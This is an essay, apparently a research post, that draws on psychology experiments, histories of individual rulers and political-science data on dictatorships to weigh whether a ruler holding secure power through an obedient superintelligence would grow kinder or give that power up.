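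There are good reasons to be cautious about the hypocrisy result. The groups were small, and the p-values for most of the main comparisons were close to .05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Stapel was later exposed for fraud, and Willem Levelt, who chaired the inquiry, counted 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications. That doesn't show that anyone faked these data, and Lammers was the lead author, but it makes an independent replication more important. There doesn't seem to have been one. Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated a different experiment by Lammers and Stapel, on power and stereotyping, with 295 people. One of its two main effects disappeared, and the other was much weaker than in the original.

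In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, František Bartoš analyzed 286 test results from 99 articles on cheating and concluded that few of the findings were likely to replicate.

The memory exercise may not even make people feel powerful. In the first two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, exercises of this kind had no significant effect on how powerful people felt or on how much they worried about their reputation. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind, which could explain such failures. Even if they are right, people in these exercises may be remembering something like a summer as a camp counselor, which involves far less power than ruling the world.

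In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders actual power over money in a variant of the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide it. A leader could choose a division that was good for the group, or one that paid the leader more but reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers chose the selfish options more often, as did leaders with more options. A second experiment, with 240 participants, tracked leaders' decisions over several rounds. People who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both high power and high testosterone.

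These leaders had no rivals to fear and couldn't lose their position, so in the model's terms the experiment raised unaccountability while leaving threat at zero. That supports cousin_it's view. But the leaders wanted money that their followers would otherwise have received, and Herd expects that kind of conflict to vanish when everything is abundant. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it tells us little about what somebody would do after 100 years.

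Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a more mixed effect in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). The effect depended on people's moral identity, meaning how important being caring, fair and so on is to their sense of themselves. In an experiment, 102 students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day, then could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults showed a similar pattern.

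If power brings out the character people already have, it needn't corrupt a good ruler. But the experiment also counts against Herd's premise that character follows circumstances, because the powerful students behaved less alike than the others in the same circumstances. It does fit his more modest claim that a ruler's values become more coherent. However, the experiment relied on the same memory exercise that has done badly in other studies, and the leaders in Bendahan's study who started out honest did not stay that way.

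### Wealth, security and generosity

Rich people already have some of the security and abundance that Herd describes, and early experiments suggested it made them less generous. In *Having Less, Giving More* (2010), Paul Piff and colleagues reported that lower-class people were more generous to strangers than upper-class people. Angelos Stamos and colleagues found no such relationship in two preregistered replications in 2020. Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle (2015) analyzed surveys of thousands of people in several countries and mostly found that higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer. In the data on donations, they also gave a larger share of their income. Other data on giving within rich countries suggest the opposite, so the safest conclusion is that wealth doesn't reliably make people either selfish or generous.

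James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tested whether rich and poor people differ in how much they care about others, without telling the participants they were in an experiment. They delivered envelopes to the wrong addresses in a Dutch city, some visibly containing cash, to see who would send them on. Rich households returned more envelopes than poor households did. Once the researchers accounted for the financial pressure on poor households and the greater value of money to them, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others.

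That result is consistent with Herd's claim that generosity gets easier as it requires less sacrifice, which is also the premise of the abundance argument. It doesn't support the stronger claim that security improves people's values, because the rich households behaved better while apparently caring no more than the poor ones.

Lottery winners are better evidence of what wealth does to people than comparisons between rich and poor, because chance decides how much each winner gets. Rich and poor people differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show the effect of wealth. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after they had won and found that large prizes lastingly increased their satisfaction with their lives. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Herd predicts that a ruler would be contented and that contented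 people seldom abuse those in their power. This study supports the first prediction.

Winning money doesn't seem to make people more egalitarian. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) surveyed 342 American lottery winners and found that bigger prizes made them more hostile to the estate tax but had little effect on their broader views about inequality. The winners' views apparently changed mainly where they stood to gain. This is only indirect evidence about secure power, because even the biggest winners still lived under the same laws as everyone else and none of them controlled other people.

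How people got their wealth may affect how readily they share it more than how much they have. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren, 2002) reports a dictator game, in which players decide how much money to share. Fewer than one in five players kept everything when the experimenters gave them the money, but roughly three-quarters did when they had earned it by answering test questions. The heir to a world empire might therefore share more readily than its founder, who would remember working for it. But the study involved small sums earned an hour earlier, and heirs can easily come to feel that they deserve their inheritance.

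### Which way to extrapolate

None of these studies involves power that is absolute, safe and permanent. Cousin_it has to assume that what happens as people become less answerable to others continues until they answer to nobody. Bendahan's experiment supports this assumption. *Social Power Increases Interoceptive Accuracy* also supports it: the paper argues that powerful people depend less on others, worry less about them and turn their attention inward, and a ruler with AI workers would depend on nobody.

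Herd's argument works only if the trend reverses once power becomes completely secure. A few experiments suggest that insecurity is a large part of the problem. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead (2010) put people in charge of small groups and told some of them that they might lose the position. Among those who were told this, leaders who liked dominating others withheld useful information from the group and excluded its most skilled member. Similar leaders whose position was secure mostly worked for the group's benefit. The leaders who behaved badly under threat were those who most wanted power, and such people are especially likely to end up ruling the world.

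Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues (2018) separated control over one's own life from power over other people, two things that usually come with a high position. People who felt more in control of their lives were less aggressive and exploitative, while people with more power over others were more so. Someone who ruled the world would have as much of both as possible, and we can't tell from the study which effect would be stronger.

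The most direct evidence for a reversal comes from a bargaining experiment by Michel Handgraaf and colleagues (2008). One player proposed how to divide some money, and the other could reduce the payoffs by rejecting the offer. Offers fell as the researchers weakened the second player's ability to retaliate, but rose again when that player had no power at all, apparently because the proposers then felt responsible for the other player. If rulers reacted the same way, they would be kinder to a completely powerless population than to a nearly powerless one.

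But it would be a mistake to rely on this. The proposers dealt with one other person, over a small sum, for a few minutes. Parents feel responsible for helpless children for much longer, but many slaveholders also felt responsible for the people almost completely at their mercy, and still whipped and sold them. Feeling responsible for people also doesn't mean letting them decide how to live. A ruler who thought of his subjects as children might look after them well and never consider that they could manage without him.

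## How have the values of long-serving rulers changed?

Nobody has ever had the secure power that Herd and cousin_it argue about, but many rulers have held ordinary power for decades, and some came to behave very differently. Their values may have changed, but new incentives or new information can also change a ruler's conduct. A king who stops invading his neighbors may have come to hate war, but he may also have nothing left to gain from invading them, or have learned that invasions take more men and money than he had thought.

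A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have good information from the start, and his incentives would be unlike any earlier ruler's. We can therefore learn little about him from dictators who changed course because of a rebellion or a bad harvest, and more from those who came to want different things.

### Rulers who repented

Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BCE, is the most famous example of a conqueror who repented. Eight years after his coronation, he conquered Kalinga, on the east coast. He later announced his repentance in edicts that his officials carved on rocks and pillars. In the thirteenth major rock edict, excerpted in Macmillan's *Governing an Indian Empire*, he says that the war killed 100,000 people, that 150,000 more were deported, and that many others died from other causes. He says he now feels deep remorse and a love of Dhamma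 (roughly, right conduct). In the translation in Oregon State University's *The Edicts of Ashoka*, he says that even a hundredth or a thousandth as many victims would have weighed on his mind.

Ashoka had won the war, so defeat didn't force him to repent, and some of the changes he made must have been inconvenient. He said his kitchens had once slaughtered hundreds of thousands of animals a day, surely an exaggeration, but now killed only two peacocks and sometimes a deer. He also told officials to bring him public business at any hour, even when he was eating or in bed, which he wouldn't have needed to do if he had only wanted to look holy.

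But Ashoka kept Kalinga, and he does not offer in any surviving edict to bring the deported people home. In the edict where he repents, he also warns the forest peoples in his territory that he still has the power to punish them. He kept the death penalty too, though eighteen years after the war he gave condemned prisoners three days between sentence and execution so that their relatives could appeal. He asked his descendants not to seek new conquests, and to be merciful if they did.

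Almost everything we know about Ashoka's change of heart comes from Ashoka himself or from pious Buddhist legends. History of Odisha's *The 13th Major Rock Edict of Asoka* points out that he didn't publish the edict about his remorse in Kalinga, where he instead promised people care and justice. He may have wanted to spare the survivors the casualty figures, or he may have meant the apology to impress people elsewhere. An EBSCO account of the edicts notes that they also reinforced his own power and holiness, since he called his subjects his children and promised them heavenly pleasures if they followed his principles. The wording of the edicts can't settle much, because many passages are unclear and translations differ widely, as Dhammika warns in *The Edicts of King Asoka*.

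Incentives may explain part of Ashoka's change. He already ruled nearly everything within reach, and governing it by preaching took few resources. But incentives don't explain why he would publicize the deaths he had caused, which few conquerors have done except to boast. He probably came to feel differently about killing, though he doesn't seem to have changed his mind about who should rule.

Mikhail Gorbachev's change of mind is much better documented, because his colleagues kept diaries and notes of what he said in private. He became the Soviet leader in 1985, intending to make the existing system work better. In early 1986 he told a French newspaper that the enemies of communism had invented the notion of Stalinism. Less than two years later he publicly called Stalin's guilt enormous and unforgivable. In 1988 he persuaded the Communist Party to accept contested elections and told the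 United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system. By 1991 he was proposing a party program close to Western European social democracy.

Gorbachev had advisors who disagreed with him and still advanced. In December 1985 Alexander Yakovlev privately suggested splitting the ruling party into two that would compete. Gorbachev thought this premature but kept promoting him. New information also mattered. So did incentives, because the economy was stagnating and the arms race was expensive. However, Leonid Brezhnev had presided over stagnation for years without concluding that voters should have a choice, and in 1988 no one could have forced that conclusion on Gorbachev. His later statements are harder to interpret because by then he was losing control. Like Ashoka, he also held on to territory. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Lithuania, which had declared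 independence, though Gorbachev denied ordering the attack.

Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain from 1939 to 1975, reversed his economic policy without any visible change in his values. He had long believed that Spain should produce nearly everything it needed. By 1959 the country had almost run out of foreign currency, and two of his ministers persuaded him to open the economy to trade and investment. Franco distrusted the plan but accepted it, and the ministers kept their jobs. The economy then grew very fast, and Spaniards became much richer. But Franco never accepted democracy, and he allowed five of his opponents to be executed by firing squad less than two months before he died.

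### Rulers who hardened

The Roman emperor Tiberius, who ruled from 14 to 37 CE, began by refusing honors and saying that people in a free country should be free to speak. When a governor sent him more tax than he had asked for, he replied that a good shepherd shears his sheep and doesn't skin them. Later the treason trials multiplied. One defendant, a historian who had praised Julius Caesar's assassins, starved himself to death after the hearing. From about 27 Tiberius lived on the island of Capri, and much of what he heard from Rome came through Sejanus, the commander of his guard. In 31 he had Sejanus killed, and then learned from Sejanus's former wife that Sejanus had poisoned Tiberius's son. Two years later he ordered the deaths of all of Sejanus's supporters who were still in prison.

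The historian Tacitus records two explanations of the change. His own is that Tiberius had always been cruel but hid it as long as there was someone he respected or feared. But he also has a senator say, just before killing himself, that absolute power had transformed Tiberius despite his great experience. Tiberius's values changed only on the second account. Neither account gives much weight to what Tiberius had learned about his son, which might have embittered anyone. Tacitus was a senator who wrote some 80 years later and disliked emperors, so he isn't a neutral source. But if he was right that fear had restrained Tiberius, Herd's hope that safety makes rulers kinder looks doubtful.

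Mao Zedong is a harder case for optimists about advice, because he responded to accurate advice by doing more of what he had been warned about. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China and merge its farms into huge communes. Officials claimed a grain harvest nearly twice the real one. By early 1959 Mao knew that they had exaggerated and had begun to restrain the campaign. His defense minister, Peng Dehuai, had found false harvest reports in his own home province. That July, during a party conference at Lushan, Peng wrote Mao a private letter in which he praised the campaign's achievements but criticized its fanaticism and waste.

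Mao had the letter copied for the whole conference and accused Peng of opposing the party. Mao said that if the army followed Peng, he himself would go to the countryside and raise another one. Peng and three officials who had agreed with him lost their posts. The party then denounced millions of others as right-wing opportunists, and local officials went back to extreme policies as the famine was spreading. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million.

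Mao may have come to care less about hungry peasants than he once had, but he also had reasons to feel threatened. Peng commanded the army and had just returned from the Soviet bloc. Khrushchev, who had denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, was openly scornful of the communes. At a meeting of 7,000 officials in 1962, Mao accepted some responsibility for the disaster, and China's president, Liu Shaoqi, blamed it mainly on human error. Four years later Mao began the Cultural Revolution, in which he turned students and workers against the party's own leaders. Liu died in custody in 1969 after the authorities denied him proper medical care. Peng died in 1974 after years of beatings and imprisonment.

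Mao had supported bloody purges of fellow communists as early as 1930, so his readiness to use violence against them was not new. His tolerance for disagreement and his view of who counted as an enemy changed more clearly. A strong army couldn't remove all of his fears, because he also worried that his successors would undo his revolution after he died, as he thought Khrushchev was undoing Stalin's. Any ruler who expects to die might share that worry, even without a living rival, though one who could live forever would not.

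Robert Mugabe's record fits the explanation from incentives better than Mao's does. When Zimbabwe became independent in 1980, he promised reconciliation with the white minority he had fought for years. He gave two ministries to white politicians and kept on the head of the old intelligence service, which had tried to kill him. Samora Machel, the president of Mozambique, had advised him not to drive white Zimbabweans out, because Mozambique's economy had collapsed when its Portuguese settlers left.

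But within six months Mugabe had arranged for North Korea to train a special brigade. From 1983 it killed perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 civilians in the regions that supported his main rival, Joshua Nkomo. Catholic bishops gave Mugabe evidence of the killings, and he denounced them publicly. The violence stopped in 1987 when Nkomo agreed to merge his party into Mugabe's. In 2000 Mugabe lost a referendum on a new constitution. White farmers were among those who had campaigned against him, and his supporters began seizing their farms. In 2002 his finance minister, Simba Makoni, wanted to devalue the currency. Mugabe called people who proposed devaluation saboteurs, and Makoni soon left the government. After Mugabe came second in the first round of the 2008 presidential election, his supporters beat and killed opposition voters until his opponent withdrew.

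The massacres came only three years after the reconciliation, which is very little time for a man's values to change. Mugabe conciliated people he needed and attacked people who could replace him, and the white farmers moved from the first group to the second. Herd could reasonably cite this case as support, since a ruler with no possible rivals would have had no reason to create the brigade. But Mugabe's generosity to the whites also depended on his incentives, because he needed their farms and skills, and a ruler with AI workers would need neither.

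### What happens as dictators stay longer

These rulers are famous because their reigns were dramatic, so they may not be typical. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz collected data on dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. The data include eight signs that a dictator has taken personal control, such as whether he appoints people for their loyalty, runs the security services himself, and has reduced the ruling party to a rubber stamp. Together, the eight signs give each dictator a score between 0 and 1 for each year. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used the data to follow 466 dictators. On average, the scores rise quickly in the first years and level off after about 20 years.

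A dictator typically starts by appointing loyal people and purges others later, if at all. Only seven dictators began by just purging the army, and they lasted less than four years on average. The 29 who purged it as a second step lasted about 16 years. But some rulers stayed a long time without taking personal control. Brezhnev ruled for 18 years and showed none of the eight signs of personal control, and Lee Kuan Yew, who ruled Singapore for 25 years, showed only one.

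The rising average doesn't prove that individual dictators become more controlling, because the ones who last are not typical. Half of the dictators were gone within about five years. Suppose there are 100 dictators, 50 who always score 0.3 and 50 who always score 0.6, for an average of 0.45. If 35 of the milder group and 15 of the harsher group lose power within ten years, the average among those who remain is 0.51, even though no individual's score has changed.

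In *The Dictator Effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. They estimated that each additional year a leader stays in office lowers annual economic growth by about 0.13 percentage points. After 20 years that comes to 2.6 points, in countries where growth averaged only 1.6 percent a year. The effect was strongest in single-party regimes. It was absent in countries with a long history as states, and there was no clear effect in oil producers.

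The published version, *The dictator effect* (2014), offers two reasons why growth might be worse in a dictator's later years: the dictator's dilemma, which leaves him with bad information, and changes in his personality caused by winning. Only the second is a change in the ruler himself, and growth figures alone don't show which is responsible. The estimate also assumes that growth doesn't affect how long a leader survives, although a bad economy can bring one down. And since only durable rulers reach their twentieth year, later years might look worse because durable rulers are worse from the start.

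One way around that problem is to compare each dictator with his own earlier self, as *No Country for Old Men* does for dictators from 116 countries. It finds that economic growth falls as their time horizon gets shorter. The explanation, which comes from the economist Mancur Olson, is that a dictator who expects to stay for decades has a selfish reason to let his country prosper, because he can tax it later, while one who may soon die or lose power gains more by taking what he can now. On this account, an aging dictator does more damage without his values getting worse. A ruler who expected to live for a million years would never reach that stage, but he might not need tax revenue, in which case he would also lack this selfish reason to let his country prosper.

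*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, January 2026) gives another explanation in which the ruler's values don't change. A new leader doesn't yet know which supporters to trust, and they don't know whether they will keep their places, so he has to reward them well. Each year he discovers and replaces some of the people he distrusts. For example, if half of the original supporters are untrustworthy in his eyes, and he finds and replaces a fifth of the remaining untrustworthy ones each year, a supporter's risk of dismissal would be 10 percent in the first year but only about 2 percent for someone still there after ten. Supporters who feel that safe will defend the leader for smaller rewards, and because they will put down an uprising, he can also do less for everyone else.

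Melnick and colleagues tested this on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, using expert ratings of conditions including corruption, fairness in public services and freedom of assembly. The longer leaders stayed, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provided, and the larger the share of benefits that went to insiders. The effect was small compared with the differences between democracies and autocracies. The researchers compared years within the same country rather than within the same reign, so the result could again reflect differences between rulers who last and those who don't. Their model also assumes that leaders want only to keep power and money and to have people they like around them. The results fit such leaders, but they don't rule out that some leaders cared about their subjects at first and later stopped.

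Dictators also become more willing to fight the longer they rule. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) analyzed military disputes involving 178 countries from 1840 to 2014. New autocrats were about as cautious as democratic leaders, but they became more likely to start disputes as their time in power grew, while democratic leaders became slightly less likely to. The explanation is again that established autocrats have less to lose. Saddam Hussein had been president of Iraq for more than ten years when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. He suffered a crushing defeat, but his core supporters kept him in power.

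*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) found good evidence that who rules a country can affect its economic growth. It examined 57 cases since 1945 in which a national leader died in office from natural causes or an accident, because such deaths come at more or less random times. Growth often changed noticeably, for better or worse, after an autocrat died, but not after a democratic leader did. A leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Jones and Olken treat a leader's quality as fixed for life, so their method can't detect whether a ruler improved or deteriorated. It is also hard to tell which rulers were good for growth. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect.

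Concentrated power may do harm however long a ruler holds it. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, report that average economic growth between 1961 and 2010 was 2.3 percent a year in autocracies with strong institutions, almost the same as in democracies, but 1.4 percent where one person or a small group held power. Their estimates changed little when they accounted for the leader's years in office. But only two of their six measures of personal rule showed a clear growth penalty in their main analysis. The measures differ so much that some count Mao's China as personal rule and others don't. Bizzarro reached the opposite conclusion in a preliminary draft covering 1967 to 2015, finding that autocracies grew faster after their leaders took more personal control.

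Economic growth is a poor measure of a ruler's values. Spain's economy boomed under Franco even though he hadn't mellowed. Millemaci (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, looked at wider measures of development and concluded that some autocracies probably grew fast because of the regime's self-interest rather than because their leaders were unusually benevolent.

### Do rulers mellow with age?

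People generally become less aggressive as they get older, and this seems to be true of elected leaders. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) studied close elections between candidates of very different ages, where chance more or less decided the winner. Countries in which the older candidate won were much less likely to get into military conflicts. The effect was larger in well-established democracies, which Bertoli and colleagues take as a sign that personal traits matter more when leaders are politically secure.

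That is mildly encouraging, but the study compares older people with younger ones and doesn't follow anyone through a long reign. A dictator's age and time in office increase together, so he might become calmer by temperament and still start more wars because he has less to fear from losing them. If physical aging causes the calming effect, a ruler whose doctors kept him physically 30 might never experience it.

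Some old autocrats loosen their control. Tanaka (2018) argues in *Aging gracefully?* that older autocrats are more likely to hold competitive elections because insiders expect to gain less from supporting someone who may soon die, and elections reduce the resulting uncertainty. An observer could easily mistake this for a change in the ruler's values. A ruler who wasn't going to die wouldn't have this reason to hold elections.

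### Rulers who have less to fear

Dictators who survive their early years tend to be safer and less accountable than new ones. They also provide less, allow fewer freedoms and start more disputes. If fear were the main reason rulers behave badly, established dictators should treat people better than new ones do. The data therefore support cousin_it's side of the dispute with Herd, though strong selection limits how much they can show.

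Herd has two good replies. First, established dictators still profit from taking things from their subjects, because money spent on schools can't be spent on palaces or police. Second, dictators who have become safer still aren't completely safe. Mao was the most powerful man in China in 1959 and still saw a plot in a private letter. If rulers improve only once no threats remain, no past dictator could have shown that improvement.

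Fear evidently made rulers behave worse in some cases and better in others. It drove Mugabe to attack his rivals' supporters, but it also kept new autocrats out of wars and, if Tacitus was right, kept Tiberius decent for years. Secure power would remove the motive for many purges but also a reason for restraint, and we can't tell from these reigns which change would matter more. The reigns were also short compared with the centuries Herd is making predictions about. The longest in Papaioannou and van Zanden's data had lasted 46 years. We also can't tell from these rulers how a man would treat subjects who could neither harm him nor give him anything he needed.

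## Would reflection lead rulers to give up power?

Ashoka came to regret conquest but never offered to stop ruling. A ruler who reflected for much longer might decide that nobody, including himself, should have so much power. His advisors would then have to ask what he wanted to do about it, because "giving up power" can mean at least three things. He could leave office and pass everything he controlled to a successor. He could accept binding limits, such as a court that could overrule him and that he couldn't abolish. Or he could let other people or AI systems make the decisions while he kept a veto.

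Different ways of giving up power would affect a ruler's subjects very differently. If he only leaves office, they get a new ruler with the same power. Binding limits reduce the power itself. If he delegates decisions but keeps a veto, he mostly reduces his workload, since he can still reverse any decision he dislikes.

### Rulers who stepped down

The Roman general Sulla marched on Rome, became dictator with no time limit in 82 BCE and published lists of citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward. He rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate, then resigned, and by 79 he was a private citizen. Appian, writing more than two centuries later, found this astonishing and guessed that Sulla was tired of war, of power and of Rome. But Sulla wasn't taking much of a risk, since by Appian's account 120,000 of his veterans were living across Italy on land and money he had given them. Sulla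 probably did believe in his constitution, but that only made him confident that Rome could run on his principles without him. About ten years later, two of his former supporters undid much of that constitution.

The emperor Diocletian abdicated in 305, after nearly dying of an illness the previous winter. The Christian writer Lactantius, who hated Diocletian for persecuting Christians, says that the emperor's deputy Galerius bullied him into stepping down. Many modern historians think he had planned to retire for years, because he had already built an enormous fortified palace at Split. When former colleagues asked him to return to power, he is supposed to have said that they wouldn't ask if they could see the cabbages he was growing. But retirement left him without the power to help his daughter when a later emperor exiled her and ignored his pleas to send her home.

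Charles V was exhausted and had severe gout when he gave up the Netherlands in 1555, Spain a few months later, and then the Holy Roman Empire. He had failed to restore religious unity in Germany, and he had left his brother to negotiate a peace with the Lutheran princes because his own conscience wouldn't let him accept it. His religious convictions therefore contributed to his decision to resign, but he didn't revise them. In retirement, he urged his daughter, who was governing Spain, to punish Protestants without mercy. He had passed his lands to his son and his brother without giving his subjects any new rights.

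George Washington gave up power twice. In 1783 he returned his commission as commander of the army to Congress, a few months after he had talked his unpaid officers out of defying it. He was healthy and popular, and nobody could have made him resign. In 1797 he left the presidency after two terms. He was 65, tired and hurt by newspaper attacks, and he had wanted to leave after his first term. The presidency also had binding limits before he took it. His resignation in 1783 is good evidence of conviction, but it didn't require him to change his mind, because he had believed throughout the war that soldiers should obey civilians. He did change his mind about slavery, but he gave up that power much more slowly. He owned more than 120 people when he died in 1799, and his will freed them only after his wife's death.

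Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, went further than any of these men. In 1998 he turned daily government over to an elected cabinet and made a reluctant National Assembly accept the power to remove him by a two-thirds vote. He later ordered a written constitution, abdicated in favor of his son in 2006 at 51, and arranged for the country's first parliamentary elections, held in 2008. Many Bhutanese begged him not to give up power, but he argued that a country shouldn't depend on one person who rules because of his birth.

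Bhutan's king had some selfish reasons to give up power, though he wasn't ill and no revolt threatened him. India had absorbed the neighboring kingdom of Sikkim in 1975, and protesters in Nepal had forced their king to accept a constitution in 1990. A royal family with little power may keep its throne longer, and his family still has the throne. He also didn't extend the new rights to everyone. His government had driven out about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people around 1990, and they had no vote in 2008. Even so, he is the best example of a ruler who accepted real limits mainly because he thought he should.

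### Choice and error in transitions to democracy

Famous abdications are rare by definition, so we can't use them to estimate how often rulers give up power willingly. Treisman (2020) tried to find out in *Democracy by mistake* by studying every move toward democracy since 1800. He listed 316 episodes using eight definitions of democratization, then dropped 46 in which he could find no reform. For each of the other 270, he read histories, diaries, memoirs and newspapers, wrote a summary, and rated how confident he was that particular explanations fit.

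He sorted the episodes into three groups. A democratization was deliberate if the ruler began the reforms before anyone overthrew him and had made no significant mistake that led to them. It was a mistake if the ruler had at some point chosen a course worse for his regime than an available alternative. It was unavoidable if the ruler lost power despite making no clear mistakes. Averaged over the eight definitions, 23 percent of the episodes were deliberate, 74 percent involved a mistake and 3 percent were unavoidable.

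Some rulers have lost power by mistake. In 1848 Louis-Philippe of France refused to let even a few more people vote, and he lost his throne to a revolution that a small concession might have prevented. Pinochet held a plebiscite in Chile because he was sure he would win, and he lost. General Abboud of Sudan allowed students to hold debates so that they could let off steam, and within weeks he was out of power.

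Treisman also counts Gorbachev among rulers whose concessions got out of hand. Gorbachev's memoirs show that he wanted a humane socialism led by a revived Communist Party. He accepted limits partly from conviction, and in 1990 he gave up the party's legal monopoly on power. But he resigned in December 1991 because the Soviet republics had dissolved the country he was president of.

F. W. de Klerk of South Africa is the clearest example of a deliberate choice made under pressure. He legalized the African National Congress and released Nelson Mandela in 1990, and handed over the presidency after losing the 1994 election. In his Asterisk essay *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman says fear of unrest was a powerful motive. Foreign sanctions also hurt, and the end of the Cold War made the ANC less frightening to whites. De Klerk later said he had come to see apartheid as wrong, and he may have meant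 it. But he spent years bargaining for a guaranteed white share of power, and conceded majority rule when he couldn't get one.

The 23 percent figure does not measure how many of these rulers acted from conviction. Treisman tested five theories of why rulers might choose democracy: to prevent a revolution, to get citizens to fight in a war, to outbid a rival party, to reduce corruption, or to end a long deadlock. None of them requires a ruler to think that his subjects deserve a say. Only about a third of the deliberate cases fit any of the five, and Treisman's explanations for the rest include foreign occupation and international pressure.

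But the 74 percent figure may include some rulers who gave up power out of conviction. Treisman counts a case as a mistake if a dictator or his party chose a successor who turned out to be a reformer. Franco trusted Juan Carlos to preserve his dictatorship, and Juan Carlos helped to end it. Franco made a mistake, but Juan Carlos gave up power on purpose, even if partly to save the monarchy. Such cases make up only 7 to 12 percent of the total, so they can't change the overall result much.

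Other scholars might classify the same events differently. Slater and Wong, in *From Development to Democracy*, argue that rulers in Taiwan and South Korea allowed democracy because they were strong and expected to do well under it. But Treisman includes Taiwan's president Lee Teng-hui among the reformers whom ruling parties promoted by mistake, and thinks South Korea's rulers were probably trying to prevent a revolution. Miller, in *Shock to the System*, finds that more than nine in ten transitions followed either a violent shock or a decision by an established ruling party that went on to win power again under democracy, and a party that expects to win the next election isn't giving up very much.

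Treisman's definition of a mistake is also broad. It covers choices that were sensible given what the ruler knew, such as failing to stop a coup he hadn't heard about. Applying it requires judging what would have happened otherwise, which is easier with hindsight. Treisman reports in Asterisk that some colleagues thought it was too easy to call a puzzling decision irrational. He answers that he first had to work out what the best decision would have been, and then look for evidence of what the ruler was thinking. A research assistant separately classified 14 of the episodes and disagreed with him about only one, but used the same sources and definitions.

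Even if his figures are too high, they give reason to doubt that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would give up power. Such a ruler would have excellent advice on keeping control, so he would seldom lose it by accident. He would also have no revolution to prevent, no war to recruit for and no rival party to outbid. Nearly all the usual causes of democratization would be missing, so he would need some other reason to step down.

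### What happens to rulers afterward

Many rulers have good reason to fear leaving office. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that 23 percent of the African rulers who had lost power since the end of the Cold War went into exile, about 8 percent went to jail and 5 percent were killed. The danger seems to influence whether rulers step down. In *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* (2010), Baturo argues that presidents are more likely to defy term limits if office is lucrative and they doubt they will keep their money and immunity after leaving.

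Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, found that leaders who had presided over mass atrocities used to go into exile about as often as other leaders. Since 1998, when British police arrested Pinochet and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to choose exile. Krcmaric thinks the threat of prosecution probably deters some atrocities, but it also gives leaders who have already committed them a reason to stay in power.

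In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) studied transitions between 1875 and 2004 and found that dictators who set the terms of their departure by leaving their own constitution in force were less likely to be severely punished.

Even a ruler whose power is secure might be afraid of what would happen to him if he gave it up. AI could remove this obstacle. When Sulla resigned as dictator of Rome, he had to rely on his veterans' gratitude for protection, but this ruler could order an AI to protect him and enforce an amnesty for the rest of his life. He would keep a little of his power over his former subjects, since they could never put him on trial, but that may be acceptable if it gets him to leave.

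### Doubt as a reason to leave and a reason to stay

If the ruler had nothing to fear, his decision would depend on what he thought of his own values and of other people's claims to a say. If he suspected that he was badly wrong about ethics, he would have a reason not to let the whole future depend on him. Other people might notice errors that he and his advisors had missed, but they could correct those errors only if they had some power. He might also come to think that people are entitled to a say in how they live, even if he would decide better. Yudkowsky thought that the programmers of a powerful AI had no claim to a larger vote than anyone else, and it is hard to see why a ruler would have a better claim.

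On the other side, a ruler has the same reason to keep power that capable agents have to protect their goals. If he gives up control, whatever he values becomes less likely to prevail, so a ruler who is sure he is right will see only a loss. Even an unselfish ruler can sincerely regard resigning as a betrayal if he believes that his subjects would neglect billions of suffering digital minds.

Uncertainty can lead a ruler to keep power. He might admit that he could be wrong and say he would gladly step down, but argue that he should wait until he is sure whom to trust, because he couldn't undo the decision.

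A rough calculation shows how long a ruler could justify delaying the handover of power. Suppose the future will last a billion years, so each year of delay wastes a billionth of it. Suppose also that a handover now has a 10 percent chance of ruining everything by giving power to the wrong people, and that further study halves this risk every ten years. Another year of study is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion. On these assumptions, the ruler should stay for about 227 years.

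This leaves out what his subjects lose by having no say for 227 years, and the chance that he will never step down because he comes to enjoy ruling or dies and leaves everything to an heir who does. If we count never stepping down as equally ruinous and put the chance of it at 0.1 percent a year, he should leave after 28 years, or at once if the chance is 1 percent a year. A ruler is unlikely to estimate this chance well, since a man who is growing fond of power may only notice that his subjects still don't seem ready.

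A ruler could guard against this by setting a date to give up power and ordering his AI to enforce it. The king of Bhutan announced in 2005 that elections would take place in 2008, and the constitution he commissioned requires later kings to retire at 65.

### Handing decisions to AI

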